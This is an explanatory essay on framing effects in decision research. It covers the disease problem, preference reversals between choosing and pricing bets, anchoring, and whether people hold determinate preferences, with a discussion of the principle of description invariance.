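# Framing effects and whether people have determinate beliefs and preferences

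## What is a framing effect, and what is a determinate belief or preference?

A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of the same thing lead people to judge or choose differently. Psychologists have studied such effects since about 1980, mostly with short written problems, and the results are central to a dispute over whether people have settled beliefs and preferences. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that people often make up a preference when a question calls for one, while others hold that the preferences are real and the experiments need a different explanation.

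*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a simple case in which people read about a new experimental treatment for a rare disease. Some learn that 85% of patients survive at least five years, and the rest learn that 15% die within five years. In studies of this kind, people who read about survival typically rate the treatment more favourably than people who read about death, although each figure implies the other.

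The most famous case, the disease problem, comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease, expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths.

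| | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will (28%) |
| Deaths | C: "400 people will die" (22%) | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will (78%) |

Programmes A and C are the same programme described in two ways, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. B and D are also the same. Yet most students chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and most chose the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

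Each student in the experiment answered only one version. Psychologists call this a between-subject design; in a within-subject design, each person sees both descriptions. The percentages therefore don't show how any one student would have answered the other version, but they do limit how many could have switched from the sure programme to the gamble. If the two groups were alike, and 72% of such students would take the sure programme on the first wording and 78% would take the gamble on the second, then at least 50% would do both (72 + 78 − 100), which is still a large share, and at most 72% would. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reads the same figures as meaning that about 75% of participants showed the effect, but that is roughly the upper limit, and the experiment did not measure the actual share.

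### Equivalent descriptions and changes of emphasis

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. "85% survive" and "15% die" are equivalent, given that every patient either survives the five years or dies within them. Prices of $1.99 and 199 cents are equivalent too. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" implies nothing about deaths unless the reader knows from the cover story that 600 are at risk and takes "200" to mean exactly 200. Some critics doubt that readers take it that way. Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, a listener might infer something from a speaker's choice of one over the other.

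Researchers on politics and the media often use "framing" in a different sense, for descriptions that draw attention to different considerations about the same policy. They call these emphasis frames. In an example that Kühberger borrows from the political scientist James Druckman, one politician calls aid to the poor a humanitarian act and another calls it government spending. Neither description entails the other. A voter who likes the policy more after hearing the first politician may simply have remembered a reason for it, which is not puzzling. Most experiments in political communication study emphasis frames. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports a review in which only about one frame in ten was an equivalence frame. Much of what is called framing in politics therefore has little bearing on whether people's preferences are settled.

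*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) provides the usual classification of framing effects that involve equivalent descriptions. Attribute framing describes one property of a thing in either positive or negative terms, as with the treatment. Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as either gains or losses, as in the disease problem. Goal framing presents either the good consequences of doing something or the bad consequences of failing to do it. For example, a leaflet might tell readers what they gain by attending a check-up or what they risk by missing one. The meta-analyses that Kühberger cites found very small and mostly insignificant effects of goal framing, so the argument about preferences rests mainly on the other two types.

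Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, lists another kind, procedural framing, in which the experimenter changes how they ask for a preference but not how they describe the options. An example would be asking people either to choose between two bets or to put a cash price on each.

### Why a change of answer is a problem

Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same judgments and choices. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman remark that theorists usually assume this principle without stating it. A theorist who represents a gamble as a set of outcomes and their probabilities has no need to state it, because that representation leaves out how the gamble was worded.

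Suppose one student would choose the sure programme after reading about lives saved, but the gamble after reading about deaths. Her answers about the same pair of programmes conflict, and there is no obvious reason to discard either when deciding which she prefers. Asking her again will not help much if her answers keep changing with the wording.

Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to the way mountains look different as a traveller moves. If one peak looks taller from the valley and another looks taller from the ridge, the traveller knows that at least one impression is wrong, but not which. A surveyor could settle the question by measuring the peaks, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that there is no such objective standard for preferences.

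Sometimes a second description does settle which preference to keep. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people faced two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000; the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so its gain is $10 larger and its loss $10 smaller. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. Almost anybody would keep the later answer here. The disease problem has no such resolution, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is not obvious which preference a person should abandon.

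Both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so a person who cares only about the average is indifferent between them and can answer either way without fault, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Similar shifts occur, though, where nobody has balanced the options. In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky of preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some respondents saw survival figures. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Of these respondents, 18% favoured radiation. Others saw the same statistics as deaths (10, 32 and 66 for surgery; 0, 23 and 78 for radiation), and 44% of them favoured radiation. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than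 among clinic patients.

### What a preference is

Writers use the word "preference" in at least three ways, and whether a person who switches when the framing changes has a preference at all depends partly on which meaning we use.

On the thinnest reading, a preference is a ranking. Ana prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea above coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference is a comparison between options, whereas a person can want tea without comparing it to anything.

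A preference can also be understood as a disposition to choose. In this sense, Ana prefers tea if she would take it when she could have either. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without referring to mental states. One difficulty is that people seem to have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery.

Finally, a preference can be an overall evaluation, which is the person's own view of which option is better, given everything she thinks is relevant. Someone comparing designs for a new building might rank one design first for sustainability and another first for looks. Philosophers call these rankings partial preferences, and her overall evaluation has to combine them somehow.

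How we describe a student who switches her answer in the disease problem depends on how we define a preference. She has a clear disposition to take the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. If she is reporting a ranking, she ranks the same two programmes in opposite orders. If she is reporting an overall evaluation, she may have one partial view that focuses on rescue and another that focuses on death, and never have combined them.

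A person's preferences are complete when, for every pair of options A and B, she prefers A to B (A ≻ B), prefers B to A (B ≻ A), or is indifferent between them (A ∼ B). Indifference means that the two options are exactly equal in value for her. Her preferences are incomplete when, for at least one pair, none of these three relations holds.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap of this kind from indifference. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure. Given a choice between the hat and $14, this person prefers neither. If they were indifferent, they would prefer $15 to the hat, because $15 is better than $14 and $14 would be exactly as good as the hat. Yet they have no preference between the hat and $15 either. So they don't value the hat and $14 equally, but have no ranking of the two.

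Gaps also differ in how a person could fill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that she can fill in exactly one way, perhaps because she already had a complete preference and only needed to reflect, from gaps that she can fill in several ways, with nothing settling beforehand which it will be. Other gaps may be impossible to fill. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, however long she thinks about it.

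### Four properties of an attitude

A belief or preference is determinate when there is a fact about what the person believes or prefers. People debating framing often conflate four properties that might bear on this. The attitude may exist before anyone asks about it, be stable across wordings, be precise enough to settle every comparison, and be consistent with the person's other attitudes. An attitude can have one of these properties and lack another, and theories of what makes it correct to attribute an attitude to someone differ on which of them matter.

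Suppose a diner reads the menu descriptions of two dishes she has never heard of and prefers the sour one. Though she formed that preference at the table, it is consistent with everything else she likes to eat.

The person with the hat, by contrast, may have valued it for years before anybody made her an offer, and all that time she would have refused $5 for it and accepted $30. Her attitude existed before the question, but it is not precise enough to determine whether she prefers the hat or $14.

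Preferences can be precise without being consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She has a definite preference between any two of the stamps. Suppose she will always pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less.

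The same distinctions apply to beliefs. Few people have ever considered whether 17 times 6 is more than 100. Someone who works it out will say yes, and will also say yes if asked whether 100 is less than 17 times 6. Her belief is new, but it does not depend on how the question is worded.

An attitude can also be long-held but unstable. For years, a shopper may have bought ground beef labeled "80% lean" and passed over beef labeled "20% fat". Her preference existed long before any psychologist asked about it, but it depends on how the same beef is labeled.

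A framing experiment directly measures whether people's answers stay the same when the wording changes. A changed answer shows that a person had no prior preference only if a preference she already held would have led to the same answer under either description. The shopper example gives us a reason to doubt that assumption. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman wrote of people who "have a definite preference" but might have a different one if the same problem were framed differently, so they did not rely on the assumption either.

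## Why are framing effects taken as evidence that preferences are constructed?

Because people's answers can change with the framing of a question, many psychologists have concluded that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. They call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while answering a question rather than retrieving it from memory. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) is the standard statement of this view, and it followed more than two decades of experiments, many of them Slovic's own.

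Slovic begins with a joke that Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler told in 1990. Three baseball umpires explain how they judge pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Applied to preferences, the joke gives three possibilities. A person might have preferences but report them imperfectly, as she might misread a thermometer. She might know her preferences directly. Or she might have no preference until she answers. Slovic thinks the experiments support the third possibility.

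The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people would answer differently if an experimenter described the same options, or asked for the same preference, in an equivalent way.
2. Nothing relevant to the choice differs between the two versions, so these people violate description invariance or procedure invariance.
3. Someone who was only reporting a preference she already held would give the same answer to both versions.
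4. So these people were not just reporting a preference they already held. They formed one while answering.

Slovic limits the conclusion to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He does not claim that a woman who has drunk coffee every morning for 20 years works out afresh each day whether she likes it. (The psychologist Nick Chater goes further, and holds that minds have no hidden depths in which to find preferences.)

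Framing effects are only part of the evidence that preferences are constructed. Much of the rest comes from experiments on procedure invariance, the principle that different ways of asking for a preference should yield the same ranking. These experiments came before those on framing, and they are better evidence in one respect, because the same people were asked in both ways.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

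In the late 1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic noticed that people attend mostly to the probabilities when they choose between gambles, and mostly to the sums of money when they price one. If so, it should be possible to design two bets such that the same person chooses one but asks more money for the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. Each pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a smaller probability of a larger win. For example, one P bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, and the $ bet paired with it gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

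In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. They chose the P bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the $ bet 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 always reversed, pricing the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Students rarely chose the $ bet and then priced the P bet higher, and 144 never did.

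The students' ratings suggest that they preferred the bet they chose, rather than seeing the two as equally good and choosing either one, as a person who cares only about average outcomes could do in the disease problem. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average rating was 3.10 when a student chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher, and 3.06 when he chose the P bet and also priced it higher.

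The students in that experiment never played the bets, so they had little reason to take care. In another experiment, 14 undergraduates played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long individual instructions. When a student named a selling price for a bet, the experimenter drew a random offer. The student sold the bet for the offered amount if it was at least as high as his price, and otherwise played the bet. Students had a reason to name honest prices, because asking too much risked missing an offer they would have liked to accept, and asking too little risked having to accept a bad one. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least some of the time.

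Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with a student about two bets. Bet A gave an 11/36 chance to win 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance to lose 150. Bet B gave a 35/36 chance to win 400 points and a 1/36 chance to lose 100. He chose B all three times. He priced A at 500, 650 and 550 points, and he priced B at 400 every time, which is the most he could win on it. His choices were consistent and his prices nearly so, but he chose B while pricing A higher.

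Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In one pair of bets, the P bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24, and the $ bet gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet.

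Economists found this hard to accept. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 reasons why the results might not matter to economics, including that the experimenters were psychologists. In 1979 they ran experiments designed to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. The traders may have gradually found out what they had preferred all along, or the penalties may have given them a reason to settle on one ranking.

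### Is there a true preference behind the two answers?

A person whose prices and choices disagree might still have a definite preference between any two options, like the stamp collector whose preferences run in a circle. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a test for this in 1990. Suppose Maria chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. The experimenter then lets her choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If she takes the $ bet over the cash, and the cash over the P bet, her choices run in a circle, since she also took the P bet over the $ bet. If she takes the cash over the $ bet, she has priced that bet at $6 even though she would rather have $5.

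Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, pricing and choosing disagreed, and nearly two thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the $ bet alone. Most of these people therefore made choices that were consistent with one another but set prices that didn't match them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that reversals occur because someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. This inflates the price of a $ bet much more than that of a P bet, where a win is nearly certain. If the starting point causes the reversals, they should be less common when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and colleagues tried prizes such as a week's pass to the local movie theatres or a dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

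This explanation is a problem for the third premise. If people overprice $ bets because they adjust too little, then perhaps they have a preference, reveal it when they choose, and misreport it when they name a price, like the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) make explicit that the original prediction, that prices and choices must yield the same order, assumed both that prices reflect preferences and that people combine payoffs and probabilities by the same rule in both tasks. One of the interviewed students gave a reason to doubt the second assumption when he said that he looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing.

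Someone who defends a true preference has to say which procedure measures it, and that is sometimes harder than it seems with the bets. Slovic describes a choice between two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. That number implies which programme a person should choose. For instance, if she would accept the more expensive programme only at a cost below $55 million, and it costs $55 million, she should choose the cheaper one. On this measure, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

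Perhaps the choices here reveal what people really think, and the arithmetic confuses them. Or perhaps people choose by the most respectable reason and think about costs only when the task forces them to. The results do not favour either explanation. The thermometer view could still be right, but its defenders would have to accept that we don't know which procedure, if any, measures the preference.

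### Prices built on a random number

Anchoring experiments support the argument from another direction. An anchor is a number that people consider before they give an estimate or a price, and their answers tend to end up closer to it. In a study by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, 55 business students at MIT looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. These are the average amounts for the students with the lowest and the highest numbers:

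| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students were far more consistent about which of two similar products was worth more than about how much either was worth. Over 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine, and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25, her ranges don't settle whether to buy either bottle at $25. But once she agrees to pay $25 for the average wine, she will pay more than that for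 the rare one, so her later prices are in a sensible order even though the first was arbitrary.

To rule out the possibility that the students lacked information about the products, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. Ninety MIT students listened to it over headphones, turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a payment (678 became $6.78), and said whether they would listen again for that amount. They then named the smallest payments they would accept to hear the noise for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those with numbers above it asked for $5.76.

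The order of the questions also mattered. Students who priced the 600-second noise first asked for $5.16, while those who had already priced the shorter ones asked for $7.15. Both groups seem to have set their first price near their anchors, whatever the length of the noise, and then asked for more for longer noises and less for shorter ones. Yet the students' social security numbers did not affect where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had spoiled.

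Another experiment tested whether people treat an anchor as a hint about the right price. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three amounts, so if students were treating them as evidence, both groups should have asked for the same payment on average. Students who had started at 10 cents asked for an average of 45 cents, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had most recently seen 90 cents and the second group 10.

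These results are strong evidence that the students had no exact price in mind, but the size of the effect is in doubt. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect. The experiments also don't show that the students had no preferences at all, since they ranked similar products, and the noise itself, much as they would have with other digits. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary from marketing research, argues more broadly that the construction view has gone too far and that lasting dispositions influence choices everywhere.

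The experiments also show why consistency is poor evidence of a prior preference. A student who prices three noises consistently, asking more for the longer ones, may have made up the first price a minute earlier.

### How many people would change their answers?

Each bettor both chose and priced, so we know that individuals gave conflicting answers. In the disease problem, each student saw only one version, so the first premise is inferred from comparing two groups.

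Suppose a share p of people would choose the sure option under one wording, and a share q under the other. Let x be the share who would choose it under both. Then p − x would choose it only under the first wording and q − x only under the second, so the share who would answer differently is p + q − 2x. The experiment does not measure x, but x must be at least the larger of 0 and p + q − 1, and at most the smaller of p and q. The share who would answer differently is therefore between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

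In the disease problem, p is 72% and q is 22%, so the share is between 50% and 94%. The two extremes look like this:

| Answer to the two versions | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme both times | 22% | 0% |
| Sure for lives saved, gamble for deaths | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble for lives saved, sure for deaths | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble both times | 28% | 6% |

The upper limit is higher than the 72% who could switch in the expected direction, because another 22% could switch in the opposite one.

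These limits come from the 1981 experiment, which found an unusually large effect. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. With those figures, anywhere from 22% to 96% of people would answer the two versions differently. So as many as 78% might give the same answer to both, in which case the argument for construction would apply to only about one person in five.

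Random variation further complicates the inference, because people sometimes answer the same question differently even when the wording stays the same. This variation alone cannot explain why one group chooses the sure option more often, since it would affect both groups alike. But it does mean that we cannot infer from the difference between the groups how many people the wording affects. A fall from 63% to 41% could mean that 22% of people reliably follow the wording and everyone else ignores it. It could also mean that every person has a 63% probability of choosing the sure option in the gain version and a 41% probability in the loss version. If each person's two answers were then independent, about 52% of people would answer the two versions differently. But about 47% would also change their answers if they saw the gain version twice, so most of the changes would not be due to framing.

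To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to question the same people more than once. Lichtenstein and Slovic could check whether errors alone explained their reversals, because they had two answers from every student. They supposed that a share p of students truly preferred the P bet, and that students made random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which a student both chose the P bet and priced it higher, and d the share in which he did both for the $ bet. Let b be the share in which he chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher, and c the share with the opposite mismatch. The model then implies

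p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. Mistakes of this kind therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

When the same people answer both versions of a framing problem, consistent answers are hard to interpret. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago explain in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that researchers have long assumed participants who discover the experiment's purpose will override their initial response to be consistent. Researchers therefore put filler questions or a delay between the two versions. If the assumption is right, consistent answers may show only that someone remembered their first answer. Stanovich and West (1998), in *Individual Differences in Framing and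 Conjunction Effects*, gave students both versions of the disease problem and found that those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to answer consistently. These students may have had firmer preferences, or they may have noticed sooner that the two problems were the same.

### How large is the effect, and when does it shrink?

The difference between groups shown different frames is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. In 1998, Kühberger found an average d of 0.31 across more than 100 studies of many kinds, with about 30,000 participants. An updated analysis 20 years later, which corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, found 0.52. For the disease problem, the Many Labs project, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments and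 pooled their results, found 0.60. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect of about the same size. An effect of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to raising the share who choose an option from 36% to 64%.

The effect also doesn't depend on the details of the original story. In 2022, Michael DeKay and colleagues varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amounts, the probabilities and the layout of the problem. The average difference between the two wordings was about 26 percentage points, and it persisted across nearly all the variations. The probabilities do seem to matter, though. *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect* (2023) presents evidence that the effect is largest at intermediate probabilities. *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) attributes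 part of the effect to how the options are described within each version.

Evidence is mixed on whether framing effects come from carelessness and whether people who thought harder would find a preference they already had. Some experimenters got smaller effects when they made people deliberate. But in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) asked half of their participants to justify their choices, and also measured how much each participant generally enjoys thinking. Neither justifying a choice nor enjoying thinking made any difference to the size of the effect. Kühberger also finds no consistent relationship with thinking style, and at most small differences by age.

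Exposure to the other description seems to reduce framing effects more than harder thinking does. In an earlier experiment, Druckman described the sure option as saving 200 people and letting 400 die, and the framing effect disappeared. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, then studied two situations that are common in politics. Some participants read a problem in one wording and then saw the opposite wording as a counter-argument. Others discussed the problem in groups that included people who had read the opposite wording. In both situations the framing effect shrank greatly and often vanished.

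Druckman's result limits what we can infer about political opinions from experiments that give people only one description, since voters usually hear from both sides. It is weaker evidence that the participants had preferences all along. A person who hears both descriptions might recover a preference that the first had obscured, or she might construct a new one using both.

### Constructing a preference without being incoherent

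In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) distinguish two claims about framing effects that people often conflate, that people construct their preferences and that these preferences are incoherent. Rationality does not require a person to have decided in advance how much she values every possible object. She could form preferences on the spot that satisfy every principle of consistency, as the diner with the unfamiliar menu did.

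This distinction is consistent with the argument's conclusion that people construct their preferences. McKenzie and colleagues themselves say that people must do so at least some of the time. But the distinction does block the further inference that people are irrational because they construct their preferences.

Their reason for resisting that step is also an objection to the second premise, that nothing relevant to the choice differs between the two versions. Participants often evaluate unfamiliar options, some of them fictitious, so they may look for clues in how the experimenter describes them. If the wording changes what a participant believes about a treatment, it may be reasonable for her to change her preference too.

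The case for construction is weaker if people treat the wording of a choice as information. Suppose a doctor has preferred one drug to another for years, but now prefers the other because she took a colleague's choice of words as a sign that it works unusually well. Her preference changed with the wording, but she had one before the conversation and revised it because she thought she had learned something.

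McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose a different test of coherence. Experimenters would measure how the wording changes people's beliefs and how those beliefs change their preferences, then check whether the two effects together account for the change in choices. The proposal does least to challenge the evidence from anchored prices, because a student who has just copied down her own social security number knows that the number has nothing to do with the value of a keyboard.

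## What does description invariance require, and do people accept it?

To call a framing effect incoherent is to assume that people ought to obey description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman thought this obvious, and supported it mainly by comparison with the other rules behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. They picked out four:

- **Cancellation.** Ignore any circumstance in which the options have the same outcome. Someone who prefers a bicycle to a guitar should also prefer a ticket that wins a bicycle if it rains tomorrow to one that wins a guitar if it rains, because neither ticket wins anything if it stays dry.
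- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.
- **Dominance.** Choose an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others.
- **Invariance.** This is description invariance under a shorter name.

After Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised counterexamples to cancellation, several theorists dropped that rule, and others dropped transitivity. They weakened the theory of rational choice so that it could still describe how people choose. Tversky and Kahneman argued that theorists could not also drop invariance or dominance, because both seem essential to rational choice. Since people violate both rules, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

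The case for invariance is that rewording a choice without changing its outcomes should not change what a person chooses. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this principle extensionality. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, adds that a person with inconsistent attitudes towards the same thing could not make ordinary decisions about it.

Breaking the rule can also cost money, as when most people chose the pair of bets that was $10 worse whether they won or lost. But Grüne-Yanoff points out that only special cases of framing lead people to a dominated option, so choosing dominated options cannot be the general reason for calling framing effects irrational. In the disease problem, for example, neither programme dominates the other.

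In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) called invariance "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible". They could think of only two ways to guarantee it. One is to translate every problem into a standard form before deciding, as business students are taught to do when they consider total assets and ignore gains and losses. The standard form is hard to choose for a public health programme, which we could assess by all deaths, deaths from disease, or deaths from the disease it targets. The other way is to judge options only by their average outcomes. That has some appeal when lives are at stake, but it would rule out preferring a safe $800 to an 85% chance of $1,000.

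### Exceptions for people who don't know everything

Fisher asks what the principle should require of human beings and considers five versions of it. The first is for a perfectly rational agent who knows everything. She evaluates a thing the same way under every description, without exception. For example, she rates Cicero's oratory and Tully's oratory the same, because she knows that both names refer to one Roman and already knows all there is to know about his speeches.

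A history student might admire the Catiline Orations, which he knows as Cicero's, but be unimpressed by some legal speeches he knows as Tully's. He doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man, so he rates Cicero's oratory higher than Tully's. He is missing a fact, but his reasoning is sound. Fisher's second version therefore makes an exception for anyone who doesn't know that two descriptions apply to the same thing.

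But ignorance alone isn't enough to justify rating the same thing differently under different descriptions. Suppose a customer tries on several dresses, the last of which is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. The shop assistant then asks how well the last dress fitted, calling it either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". If the customer would rate the fit higher on hearing "Givenchy", she is being snobbish, since she has just worn the dress and learns nothing more about its fit from the label. The third version therefore requires the ignorance to be relevant. The person must think the descriptions might apply to different things, and the differences she has in mind must be ones that would justify different ratings. The student meets this condition, but the customer doesn't. Fisher believes that theorists of rational choice already assume something like this version, though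 she knows of nobody who had stated it explicitly.

Her fourth version takes account of how a person interprets the words in the context of the judgment. In experiments, people typically rate a basketball player higher when they read that he made 40% of his shots than when they read that he missed 60%. Suppose a reader would take "made 40%" to mean at least 40% and "missed 60%" to mean at least 60%. A player described the first way might then be better than one described the second way, and the reader's two ratings would be consistent with what the reader took the sentences to mean.

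The fourth and last version deals with differences in background. Suppose the reader takes both percentages as exact but infers from "made" that 40% is good compared with other players. (People tend to choose "made" when a player shoots relatively well.) The wording then changes her beliefs about other players' records but not about this player's. Whether the fourth version permits her to rate the performance differently under the two wordings depends on whether being better than other players is part of a performance or only part of its surroundings. Fisher leaves that metaphysical question open and adds a separate exception. A person may rate the same thing differently if she doesn't know that the background is the same, believes that it could differ, and would be justified in rating the thing differently if it did.

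The verdicts on the four cases, if we hold each person to each version, are as follows:

| Case | No exceptions | Ignorance | Relevant ignorance | Own interpretation | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student rates Cicero above Tully | Violation | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Customer rates the "Givenchy" fit higher | Violation | Excused | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Reader takes "40%" as "at least 40%" | Violation | Disputed | Disputed | Excused | Excused |
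| Reader infers that 40% is relatively good | Violation | Depends on what counts as the object | Depends on what counts as the object | Depends on what counts as the object | Excused |

People still break the final version if they know that both descriptions apply to the same thing against the same background but rate it differently. Fisher complains that experimenters have seldom checked for this, because they have paid too little attention to what participants took the descriptions to mean. If she is right, Tversky and Kahneman have not yet established that a theory of rational choice must misdescribe people. Their participants may have broken the version for all-knowing agents while obeying the one for human beings. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez would drop the principle in many contexts, partly to bring the theory closer to behaviour. Fisher replies similarly that there is no need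 to drop it for that reason until someone shows that people systematically break it.

These exceptions might excuse carelessness. A student in the disease problem might read that 600 people are at risk and that exactly 200 will be saved, but never do the subtraction. If the student therefore counts as not knowing that the programme lets 400 die, the principle excuses the kind of lapse it should detect. Otherwise, a theorist has to say how much arithmetic a rational person must do. Fisher mentions this difficulty in a footnote but does not resolve it, and it seems to me the weakest point in an otherwise persuasive set of amendments.

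### Who decides whether two problems are the same?

How to classify the "disputed" cases in the table depends on whose view of the descriptions counts. Theorists have proposed several tests of equivalence, but none is generally accepted. The linguist Bart Geurts suggested substituting one description for the other inside a longer sentence. Someone who is glad that 200 people will be saved would hardly say that she is glad that 400 will die, so on this test the descriptions differ in meaning. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such a difference matters unless the descriptions also convey different information. The philosopher John Broome would treat two outcomes as the same if it is irrational to prefer one to the other. Grüne-Yanoff observes that this test is little help here, because invariance was supposed to explain what rationality requires.

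Kahneman and Tversky came to prefer letting the decision maker judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. In their 1986 paper, description invariance applies to any two descriptions that she would regard, on reflection, as describing the same problem. Kahneman explained in 2000 that she should consider both versions and decide whether they differ enough to justify different choices. This removes the need for a "judgment from on high about what is truly equivalent". A doctor fails by her own standard if she looks at survival figures and death figures side by side, says that they present the same choice, and finds that she had chosen differently for each.

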